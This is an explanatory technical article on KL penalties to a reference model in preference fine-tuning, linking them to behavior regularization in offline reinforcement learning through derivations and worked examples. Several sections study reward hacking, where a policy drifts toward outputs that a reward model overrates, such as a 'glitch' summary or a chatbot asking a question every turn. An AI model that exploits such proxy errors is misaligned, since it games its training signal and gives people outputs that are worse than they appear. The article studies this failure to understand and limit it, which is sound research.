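# KL Penalties to a Reference Model in Language Model Fine-Tuning, Seen as Behavior Regularization

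## What is the reference-model penalty, and what is extrapolation error?

The reference-model penalty is a term that developers subtract from the training objective when they fine-tune a language model on human preferences. It grows as the model's distribution over answers moves away from that of a fixed earlier version, the reference model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between the two distributions. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from recorded data alone, use nearly the same term and call it behavior regularization. They use it because a learned estimate of an action's value can be badly wrong for actions missing from the data, and a system that maximizes the estimate will drift toward those actions. Many people who train language models give a similar reason for their penalty.

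### Fine-tuning on preferences

Pretraining on a large body of text teaches a language model to continue a document, not to answer a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, a plant-breeding treaty and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

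An early OpenAI project shows how the further training works. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes training a model to summarize Reddit posts well. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained a pretrained model to reproduce the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, using a filtered set of 123,169 posts. The resulting model could already write summaries, and it served as both the starting point for later training and the reference model, π_ref.

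The team then collected preference pairs by paying labelers to read a post and two candidate summaries and pick the better one. The candidates came from the supervised model, later versions of the model in training, the original human summaries and various baselines. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

A comparison is not yet a score, and reinforcement learning needs a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, supplies the link. It gives each item i a positive strength p_i and sets the chance that a judge prefers i to j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as exp(r), where r can be any number, the chance that response y₁ beats response y₂ on prompt x becomes

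P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two summaries with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a summary's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The reward model, here a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer, produces the score r(x, y). Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the pairs. The loss is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen summary two points above the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores the chosen summary two points below, so training adjusts the model most on the pairs it gets most wrong.

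That formula depends only on differences in score, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change its result. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by giving the human-written summaries a mean score of 0. The loss includes only responses that somebody compared. The network can still score any other response, but the accuracy of that score depends on how well the network generalizes.

In the last stage the model becomes a policy, π, in the sense of reinforcement learning: a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The action here is a whole response. Lambert points out that one prompt and one response make up a complete episode, because in the standard setup the response does not determine the next prompt. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses, obtains their scores from the reward model and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses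 become more likely. The quantity it maximizes, averaged over prompts, is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response drawn from π and β, the penalty coefficient, sets the price of moving away. In the summarization project the method worked well. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a purely supervised model ten times as large.

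### KL divergence on three responses

For a given prompt, the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

with the sum running over all responses y. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses and that training has moved the model from the second column of this table to the third.

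| Response | π_ref | π | log(π / π_ref) | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 | −0.18 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | +1.79 | +1.08 |

The contributions add up to 0.75 nats. Two identical distributions would give zero. The order of the two arguments matters. KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference model's responses instead, is 0.56 nats. The version in the table is the usual one in preference fine-tuning, partly because it is easy to estimate. The trainer samples a response from the policy, computes the log-probability each model gives it, and subtracts the reference model's from the policy's.

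The direction of the KL divergence also affects which changes the penalty discourages most. A policy that always answered C would have a divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats. A policy that never answered C and split its probability between A and B in the old proportions would have a divergence of only 0.11 nats. So the penalty is large for a policy that favors answers to which the reference model gives low probability, and small for one that stops giving some of the reference model's answers.

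Suppose the reward model scores the responses 1, 2 and 4. The reference model's average score is then 1.7 and the new policy's is 3.0, a gain of 1.3. The penalty is 0.75 at β = 1, which is less than the gain, but 1.5 at β = 2, which is more. The next section derives the best policy for a given β. The penalty for shifting probability to C depends only on how improbable C is under the reference model, so it would be the same whether C were a brilliant summary or nonsense that the reward model overrates.

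In practice β is awkward to set. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the first OpenAI paper on this kind of training, noted that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments the team therefore chose a target divergence and used a controller that adjusted β by at most 2% per update to hold the policy there.

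### Learning from a fixed dataset

Language models are an unusual setting for reinforcement learning. Usually, an agent such as a robot or a game player repeatedly takes an action in some state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It tries to maximize its total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ a little below 1. Many algorithms learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The agent improves by trying actions and updating its estimates from the results.

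In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm cannot try actions and observe the results. It receives a fixed set of recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and must produce the best policy it can from them (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Medicine is one of the paper's examples, because the treatment histories of real patients can provide the data, while letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be unacceptable.

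The policy that produced the records is called the behavior policy, μ. Often there was no single policy, since many doctors or many versions of a program may have contributed. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) therefore defines μ as the frequency of each action in the dataset, given the state, which works however mixed the sources were. Researchers usually can't inspect μ directly, so they fit a second model to imitate the recorded actions and use it in place of μ.

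A policy that only copies the logged actions needs no value function, but one that improves on them must sometimes act differently, which requires estimating what would have happened. Consider a state in which the log contains two actions, with true values 3 and 4. A third action, with true value 1, is available but was never taken. The value network still produces an output for this action, and estimates its value at 9. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value therefore takes the third action and earns 1, when copying the better logged action would have earned 4.

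The error then spreads to earlier states, because a value network usually learns from its own estimates. In the Bellman backup, the training target for an action is the immediate reward plus γ times the best estimated value in the next state. Suppose a logged action in an earlier state earns no immediate reward and leads to the state just described. With γ = 0.9, its target should be 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, but the network computes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, even though no data about the earlier state is missing. If another logged action in the earlier state is reliably worth 5, the policy now chooses the action estimated at 8.1 instead, which actually yields 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

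Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this failure extrapolation error. They traced it to three related sources. The data may lack the action, a finite sample may misrepresent where an action leads, and the training loss gives most weight to actions that are common in the data, which need not be the ones the new policy prefers. The network's scores for unfamiliar actions can be too high or too low, and a score of −5 for the third action would have done no harm. The errors become harmful because maximization selects the overestimates.

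Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one, two agents ran the same algorithm and learned from the same stream of data for a million steps, but only one agent chose the actions that produced the data. The other agent did far worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent was given a million transitions recorded by a trained expert. It soon turned to actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn.

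In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Larger datasets did not solve the problem, as would be expected if it were ordinary overfitting. The agent's actual returns were negative while its estimated values were large and positive. They also bounded how error spreads backward. The error in an action's value is at most the new error from the current round of training, plus γ times the largest error among the actions available in the next state.

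An agent that can act in the world corrects such mistakes through experience. It tries the third action, receives 1 instead of 9, and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even help in that setting, because they lead the agent to explore places it knows little about. With a fixed dataset, the agent can't try the action, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

Behavior regularization replaces the missing correction with a leash. In the version that uses KL divergence, the policy maximizes, in each state s,

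E[Q(s, a)] − β KL(π(·|s) ‖ μ(·|s)).

In the running example, suppose the imitation model gives each logged action a probability of 0.495 and the third action 0.01. A policy that always takes the third action then has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the imitation model, while one that always takes the better logged action has a divergence of 0.7. At β = 1, the third action still has the higher penalized value, 4.4 against 3.3. At β = 2, it has the lower one, −0.2 against 2.6. The penalty leaves the network's wrong estimate of 9 unchanged, but the policy no longer acts on it. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts constraints of this sort among the simplest remedies for the mismatch between the data and the learned policy.

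### The claim about language models

Replacing μ with π_ref and Q with the reward model turns this objective into the one used in preference fine-tuning. The resemblance is partly historical, since Ziegler and colleagues took their KL term from work by Jaques and colleagues. Wu and colleagues list part of that work as a case of offline reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues also made the earliest clear statement that the penalty stops the policy from moving "too far from the range where r is valid". A year later, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the term keeps the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study that replaced human raters with AI ones, instead describes the symptoms, as drift into text that scores highly but reads badly. The claim still appears in *Gradient Regularization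 Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which reports that periodically moving the reference model forward works better than weakening the penalty. It attributes this to the KL term holding the policy near the reward model's "good region".

The argument for the penalty is that it keeps the policy on responses whose reward scores can be trusted. The reward model is accurate enough on responses like those that people compared, most of which came from the reference model or something close to it. A response to which the reference model assigns very low probability therefore probably differs from anything in the comparisons, so its score deserves less trust.

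Ziegler and colleagues had some evidence of this danger. They saw a problem in the reward model's shift from scoring the original model's samples to scoring the trained policy's, and countered it by collecting fresh human labels on the policy's outputs during training. On Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the policy trained this way 71% of the time over one whose reward model learned only from the original model's samples. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a cheerful tone, the fresh labels made no difference.

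The people who make this claim also credit the penalty with other effects. Both OpenAI papers say it keeps the policy's outputs varied. In the tone experiments, the labelers judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty can therefore improve results for reasons unrelated to the reward model's reliability, which makes the claim harder to test.

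The claim also does not imply that the penalty improves the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a faulty score without correcting the score. The fullest statement of the claim comes from critics, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They connect the penalty to older reinforcement learning algorithms, where a KL limit keeps the policy close to the data so that estimates of each action's advantage stay reliable. Preference fine-tuning samples fresh responses from the current policy, so those estimates are sound, but the reward itself is still doubtful. They write that the penalty's main purpose in preference fine-tuning is to contain the reward model's errors by keeping the policy near the distribution on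 which that model was trained. They also argue that for some kinds of error, a small KL divergence gives no protection.

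## What does the penalty do to the model's answers?

For any one prompt, a single policy maximizes E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), which can be derived in a few lines of algebra. This policy is the same for any training algorithm, because it depends only on the objective.

### The best policy for a given β

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. The task is to choose a probability π(y) for every response so that

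Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

is as large as possible, while the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a sliver of probability to response y changes this sum, per unit added, by its derivative:

r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β.

At the best policy the derivative must be equal for all responses. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would improve the result. The final −β is the same everywhere, so some constant c satisfies

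r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = c for every y.

Solving for the logarithm gives (r(y) − c) / β, and exponentiating both sides gives π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) exp(−c/β). The last factor does not depend on y, so the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 fixes it. The best policy is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) proves the same result with a Lagrange multiplier, on the condition that the reference model gives some probability to every response the policy uses, since the penalty is otherwise infinite. The derivative above grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero, so the best policy gives at least a small probability to every response that the reference model can produce.

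Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. The odds of one response against another under π* are their odds under π_ref multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), where r₁ and r₂ are their rewards. A response that is ten times less likely than another under the reference model therefore becomes equally likely under π* if its reward is about 2.3β higher. π* stays close to the reference model when β is very large, and puts almost all its probability on the highest-scoring response when β is near zero.

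Substituting π* into the objective gives a second useful form:

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right is the same for all policies, so training with the penalty amounts to reducing the policy's divergence from π*, the unique optimum. Direct preference optimization (DPO), covered in a later section, inverts the formula to compute a reward from a policy's probabilities.

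### Four possible summaries

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary and the model has only four possible answers: a plain summary, a good one, a padded one, and a glitch, which is a worthless string that the reward model happens to score very highly. Proxy reward is the reward model's score, and gold reward represents what people want. The table shows the formula's results at three values of β.

| | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Reference | β = 4 | β = 2 | β = 1 |
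|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 70% | 64.0% | 57.3% | 36.7% |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 28% | 32.9% | 37.8% | 39.9% |
| Padded | 2 | −1 | 1.99% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| Glitch | 8 | −5 | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.45% | 15.6% |
| Expected proxy reward | | | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| Expected gold reward | | | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.46 |
| KL(π* ‖ π_ref), nats | | | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.16 |

The percentages in the last column come from multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(0), exp(1), exp(2) and exp(8), which gives 0.700, 0.761, 0.147 and 0.298, and dividing each product by their sum, Z = 1.906. The equal-value condition also holds, since the score minus the log-ratio is 8 − log(0.156/0.0001) = 0.645 for the glitch and 0 − log(0.367/0.7) = 0.645 for the plain summary.

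As β decreases, proxy reward keeps rising, while gold reward rises a little and then falls sharply. Between the reference model and β = 2, the probability of the good summary rises by 9.8 percentage points, which adds 0.098 to gold reward, while the padded summary and the glitch together subtract 0.046. Between β = 2 and β = 1, the good summary gains only 2 more points, while the glitch gains 15, which subtracts 0.76 from gold reward.

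The glitch grows mostly at low β because its starting probability is so small and its factor so large. Going from no tilt to β = 2 multiplies its odds against the plain summary by 55, but its probability is still below half a percent. Lowering β from 2 to 1 multiplies the odds by 55 again, which makes the glitch a sizable share of all answers.

As 1/β increases, the expected value of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward under the current tilted policy, as *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) shows for exponential tilting in general. Gold reward therefore improves as long as the current policy's answers with higher proxy scores tend to be better. In the example, the covariance between gold and proxy reward is +0.15 under the reference model and −0.05 at β = 2. It crosses zero at a β of about 2.15, where gold reward peaks at 0.312. Below a β of about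 1.45, the policy has a lower gold reward than the reference model.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same zero-covariance condition to find the best setting for a method that samples several responses and picks one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. The researchers also reproduced the pattern with real text. They had a small language model write 60,000 responses to one prompt, then made the proxy equal to the gold reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. As they chose the best response from more samples, gold reward rose and then fell. The experiment shows the effect of such an error but not how common it is, because the researchers introduced it themselves.

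A developer who tested the example's reward model on the reference model's answers would probably notice nothing wrong. Proxy and gold reward have a correlation of 0.62 on those answers, and a test of 1,000 sampled answers has less than a 10% chance of including the glitch. On the β = 1 policy's answers, the correlation is −0.93. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same reversal in a traffic simulation, where a policy trained on a proxy reward learned to stop cars indefinitely on highway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. The proxy tracked the true reward well on the base policy's behavior, but not on behavior that the base policy made very unlikely.

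### A penalty and a budget are the same problem

Some papers replace the penalty with a KL budget, K. They maximize E[r] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K. The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a price β to the limit and maximize

E[r] − β (KL(π ‖ π_ref) − K).

The term βK does not depend on the policy, so for each β the optimal policy is still π*. The remaining step is to find the β at which the divergence of π* equals K. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that this solution is unique. In the table, a budget of 0.05 nats corresponds to β = 2 and a budget of 1.16 nats to β = 1. A budget above log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, has no effect, because even a policy that always gave the glitch would stay within it.

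*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that each point on the resulting curve is the highest proxy reward available at that divergence. Yang and colleagues add that any method that comes close to the curve must also produce nearly the same policy. If a policy stays within the budget and its reward is ε below the best, its divergence from π* is at most ε/β. A better optimizer therefore does not remove the glitch, because it brings the policy closer to a π* that contains it.

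The KL penalty and a budget on the KL divergence are exactly equivalent for one prompt and one reward function, but they behave differently when either changes. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward model. Under a fixed budget, rescaling the rewards doesn't change the optimal policy. With a single β, the policy moves far from the reference on prompts whose responses receive widely spread scores and little on the rest, whereas a separate budget for each prompt implies a different β for each. A cap on the average divergence over all prompts corresponds to a single shared β.

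For a small tilt, the divergence is roughly the variance of the reward under the reference model divided by 2β². In the example, this gives 0.008 nats at β = 4, close to the true 0.010, but only 0.13 nats at β = 1, where the true value is 1.16. The glitch contributes almost nothing to the variance under the reference model, so extrapolating from large β misses the jump in divergence.

### Why the direction of the divergence matters

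Researchers often call the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), the reverse KL, and KL(π_ref ‖ π) the forward KL. As the earlier three-response example showed, the reverse KL is large for a policy that favors answers that are rare under the reference model, and small for one that drops some of the reference model's answers. The forward KL does nearly the opposite, mainly discouraging the policy from dropping answers.

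Suppose a policy moves 16% of its probability to some rare response and shrinks all the others in proportion. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is about 1 nat if the reference probability was one in 10,000 and nearly 3 nats if it was one in a billion. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is about −log 0.84, or 0.17 nats, in both cases, because it averages over the reference model's responses, which almost never include the rare one.

Suppose the policy drops the good summary, which made up 28% of the reference model's answers, and spreads its probability proportionally over the others. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is then only −log 0.72, or about 0.33 nats, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) notes more generally that a response's contribution to the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), vanishes as the policy's probability for it goes to zero, and connects this to reports that preference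 fine-tuning makes models less varied.

The four-summary problem shows how the reversed penalty behaves with a faulty reward. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives each response's probability under this penalty as β π_ref(y) / (C − r(y)), where the constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 4 the glitch receives 48%, against 0.07% under the usual penalty. Because the two penalties are on different scales, it is fairer to compare them where both give the glitch 16%, which takes a β of about 6.4 for the reversed penalty. The plain, good and padded summaries then receive 56%, 26% and 2%, almost exactly their old proportions, and gold reward is about −0.55, compared with −0.46 under the usual penalty. The reversed penalty preserves the reference model's variety, but it adds the glitch and misses most of the gain from the good summary.

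So if scores for rare responses may be unreliable, the usual direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the suitable one. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both directions while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning and found that the usual one worked better. The paper's explanation is that the other direction kept the answers more varied than is useful in mathematics. This result is only weak support, because it comes from a single small model and the explanation concerns variety, not faulty rewards.

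### From tokens to whole responses

A language model writes a response one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text so far, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where y_t is token number t and y_<t is the text before it. Trainers compute the penalty this way, by adding up the differences for the tokens that the policy sampled. Averaged over the policy's responses, the KL divergence of the whole is the sum over positions of the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, taken at the partial texts that the policy itself writes.

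The penalty grows with the length of the answer. A policy that differs from the reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token has a divergence of 0.5 nats on a 50-token summary and 10 nats on a 1,000-token explanation, even though its style has changed by the same amount in both. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) therefore sets the budget in proportion to the number of tokens.

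The sum also doesn't show which tokens account for the difference. A response with a reference probability of one in 10,000 may contain one token to which the reference model gives that probability, or 87 tokens to which it gives 90% each. The second response is ordinary text. Almost any specific long response is extremely improbable, so each summary in the example is best treated as a group of similar responses. The group's total reference probability determines how much the divergence increases when the policy produces more responses like these.

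The tilt is harder to split into per-token steps, because the reward usually arrives only at the end. To follow π* token by token, a model would have to multiply each candidate token's reference probability by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the text from there, and then rescale. At β = 1, exp(r/β) is 2,981 for the glitch and 1 for the plain summary. If a certain opening word leads to the glitch once in a thousand times and otherwise to the plain summary, the average for that word is about 4, so its probability roughly quadruples relative to a word that always leads to the plain summary. Balasundaram and Rameshwar derive a step-by-step form like this for a simplified model in which each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text and the reward adds up along the way. For a real model, as Khalaf and colleagues point out, the number of continuations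 grows exponentially with the remaining length, so nobody can compute the average exactly, and developers instead train a network to approximate π*.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for π* is Bayes' rule. In Bayesian inference, a prior distribution expresses what someone believes before seeing evidence. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling gives the posterior. Here π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and π* is the posterior.

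This can be made precise with an imaginary yes-or-no event, "this response is optimal", whose probability for response y is exp(r(y)/β). A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Rewards with an upper limit can always be shifted to meet this condition, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves π* unchanged. Conditioning the reference model on the event gives π* exactly. A network usually cannot represent this posterior perfectly, so training with the penalty finds the closest distribution the network can represent, a standard technique called variational inference.

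In this Bayesian reading, the reference model sets the prior odds and the reward supplies the evidence. The prior odds of the glitch against the plain summary are 1 to 7,000. At β = 1 the evidence favors the glitch by a factor of 2,981, which raises the odds to 0.43 to 1, with probabilities of 15.6% for the glitch and 36.7% for the plain summary. At β = 2 the factor is 55, the square root of 2,981. Halving β squares every such factor, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

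Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain the penalty's purpose. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse and cite loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation as signs of it. Full collapse occurs only at the end point of optimization, which a real training run may never approach. Still, the argument gives a theoretical basis for the OpenAI papers' remark that the penalty keeps outputs varied. For example, if the only requirement is that a chatbot never curse, the posterior is the reference model with the cursing responses removed and the other responses in their original proportions.

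Training can fail because the target is wrong or because the algorithm doesn't reach it. The collapse in the four-summary example comes entirely from a wrong target, since the table assumes perfect optimization at every β.

Proponents of the Bayesian reading acknowledge that it offers little help in choosing β. They also leave unexplained Bai and colleagues' observation that reward during training grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The small-tilt approximation may explain it. When the tilt is small, the gain in reward is about the variance divided by β, and the divergence is about the variance divided by 2β², so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. If rewards follow a bell curve under the reference model, this proportionality holds for π* at any β.

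Under the Bayesian reading, the formula also treats the reward model as equally reliable for every response, since the same β applies to all of them. Someone weighing evidence would normally trust it less where its source is less reliable. Two responses with equal reference probabilities and equal scores receive equal probabilities under π*, even if the reward model learned from thousands of comparisons like one of them and from none like the other. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* studies a version that also raises π_ref to a power, which adjusts the weight of the prior separately. A power of 1.2 at β = 1 cuts the glitch from 16% to 3.5%, but the same power applies to every response, and gold reward, at 0.21, is still below the reference model's.

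If somebody knew the glitch's score was unreliable and lowered only that score from 8 to 2, gold reward at β = 1 would be 0.38, better than any β can achieve with the original score. A large β limits the harm from the glitch only by holding back the good summary as well. The penalty depends only on how rare a response is under the reference model, so it guards against unreliable scores only to the extent that the responses with those scores are rare under that model.

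## Is it the constraint that offline reinforcement learning uses?

The penalty in preference fine-tuning comes largely from work on offline reinforcement learning, and the two fields use the same formula. But the settings differ, and some of the original reasons for the penalty don't apply to fine-tuning.

### How the penalty reached language models

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, and found that its tunes wandered. It then used reinforcement learning to reward the network for following rules of music theory, while penalizing its KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original network. The method came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a given policy. The rules captured only part of what makes a melody good, and the purpose of the penalty at this stage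 was to keep training on them from overwriting what the network had learned from real music.

A second purpose appeared in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), which tried to improve a chatbot using only a fixed batch of conversations. The batch held 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. The replies came from over 40 dialog models with different architectures, trained on movie scripts or Reddit threads. The researchers computed rewards from features of the conversations, such as positive sentiment or laughter in the user's answer, the length of the conversation, and whether the bot asked a question. Each action was the choice of the next token from a vocabulary of 20,000, and the algorithm learned a value Q for every choice through Bellman backups.

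With so many actions and so few conversations, the batch covered almost none of the possible choices. The team worried about what their follow-up paper calls extrapolation error. They therefore penalized divergence from a pretrained language model, reasoning that words with high probability under that model were realistic and likely to be in the batch.

Ninety crowdworkers chatted with the trained bots and rated them on five seven-point scales. Ordinary Q-learning scored a total of 11.9 out of 35, and two versions with the penalty scored 14.0 and 14.7, but the penalized bots did not beat the pretrained model on quality. The follow-up paper, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), reports the full comparison, using a larger batch of 46,061 pairs and 80 new raters. The pretrained model scored 16.0, the penalized bots 12.2 and 11.3,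 and the unpenalized one 8.7. The penalized bots drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users than the pretrained model did, but they repeated themselves more. In these experiments the penalty reduced the damage from offline training but did not raise the bots' quality above the pretrained model's.

The experiments also do not show that extrapolation error caused the damage. The unpenalized bot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. A program can exactly compute a reward for asking questions from the text, so a policy can exploit it without any mistaken estimate. The same bot produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?", which fit the extrapolation account better. The penalty reduced both problems, so its success does not distinguish reward exploitation from extrapolation error.

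Ziegler and colleagues cited both lines of work by Jaques's group as the source of their KL term, but they used PPO instead of Q-learning and a reward model trained on human choices instead of automatic signals. Their policy also generated two million new responses during training, whereas the dialog bots had learned from existing ones. The purposes they gave for the penalty all have precedents in the earlier work. Variety was a goal in both the melody and the dialog papers, and coherence resembles the preservation of musical knowledge. Keeping the policy in the range where the reward model is valid adapts the argument about actions the data doesn't cover, with the reward model in place of Q. Stiennon and colleagues cited the dialog work for the term and dropped coherence from the list of purposes.

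### Two places to put the penalty

While language researchers were adopting the penalty, Wu and colleagues were comparing its forms in robotics simulations. Their framework, behavior regularized actor critic (BRAC), trains a value network alongside a policy. In both of its main versions, the policy maximizes the estimated value minus the penalty, as in the objective given earlier. The versions differ in how they train the value network. One uses the ordinary Bellman target. The other also subtracts the penalty for the next state, s′, so that the target becomes

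r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − β KL(π(·|s′) ‖ μ(·|s′))], with a′ drawn from π.

The earlier example of extrapolation error, in which the network valued a never-logged action at 9 instead of 1, shows why including the penalty in the target can matter. The state before it offered a choice between an action that led there and one reliably worth 5. If these two actions are equally common in the data, the penalty does not favor either. At β = 1 the policy still prefers the overrated action in the later state, so the ordinary target values the action that leads there at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the policy makes the same mistake as before. With the penalty in the target, that value is 0.9 × (9 − 4.6), or about 4, and the policy takes the action worth 5.

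Language model fine-tuning corresponds to the version with the penalty in the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual implementation, in which the trainer applies the reward model's score at the end of the response and spreads the KL penalty over the tokens. The return for an early token therefore includes the penalties for any later departures from the reference model that it leads to. If the whole response counts as one action, there is no next state, so the target is the score and the two versions are identical.

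Wu and colleagues tested the versions on four simulated robots. For each robot they recorded five datasets of a million transitions, using a half-trained policy with various amounts of added noise. Putting the penalty in the target worked slightly better in most cases, and a fixed β did slightly better than one adjusted automatically to meet a limit on divergence. Four measures of distance, two of them forms of the KL divergence, gave similar results, and all produced policies much better than the ones that had collected the data. The version with a KL penalty in the target also clearly beat the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, which samples candidate actions from an imitation model and uses the value network to choose among them. In robotics, then, behavior regularization improved on the policy it started from, which it had not done for the chatbots.

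The researchers also found that the learned values poorly predicted how well a policy performed, so they chose β by running policies in the simulator, which a truly offline learner could not do. Similarly, a developer who fine-tunes a language model cannot choose β by the proxy reward, because a smaller β always raises it.

The best policy also has the same form in offline reinforcement learning as in fine-tuning. Levine and colleagues describe a family of offline algorithms that first solve the KL-constrained problem exactly, which gives a policy proportional to μ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β). This is π* from the previous section, with μ in place of the reference model and Q in place of the reward. The algorithms then train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighted by exp(Q/β).

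### Distance and support

A KL penalty limits how far the policy's probabilities move from those in the data. Kumar and colleagues argued that a policy should instead be free to choose among the actions covered by the data in any proportion, because extrapolation error comes from actions that the data do not cover. Their support constraint forbids actions whose probability under μ is below a threshold ε and leaves all other actions unpenalized.

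The two constraints differ most when the behavior policy is nearly random. Suppose the log contains a million decisions in one state, spread evenly over 100 actions. Each action then has 10,000 records, so its value is easy to estimate. But a policy that always takes the best action has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the data, and a strong penalty would push it back toward random choice. A support constraint with ε = 0.005 would not penalize it. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly criticizes existing constraints because they can trap a policy in common but poor actions when the good ones are rare in the data.

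Kumar and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. One term in the bound measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the data, and the other measures how much is lost by excluding the best policy. Loosening the constraint raises the first term and lowers the second. The first term is part of the theory of coverage, which a later section applies to language models.

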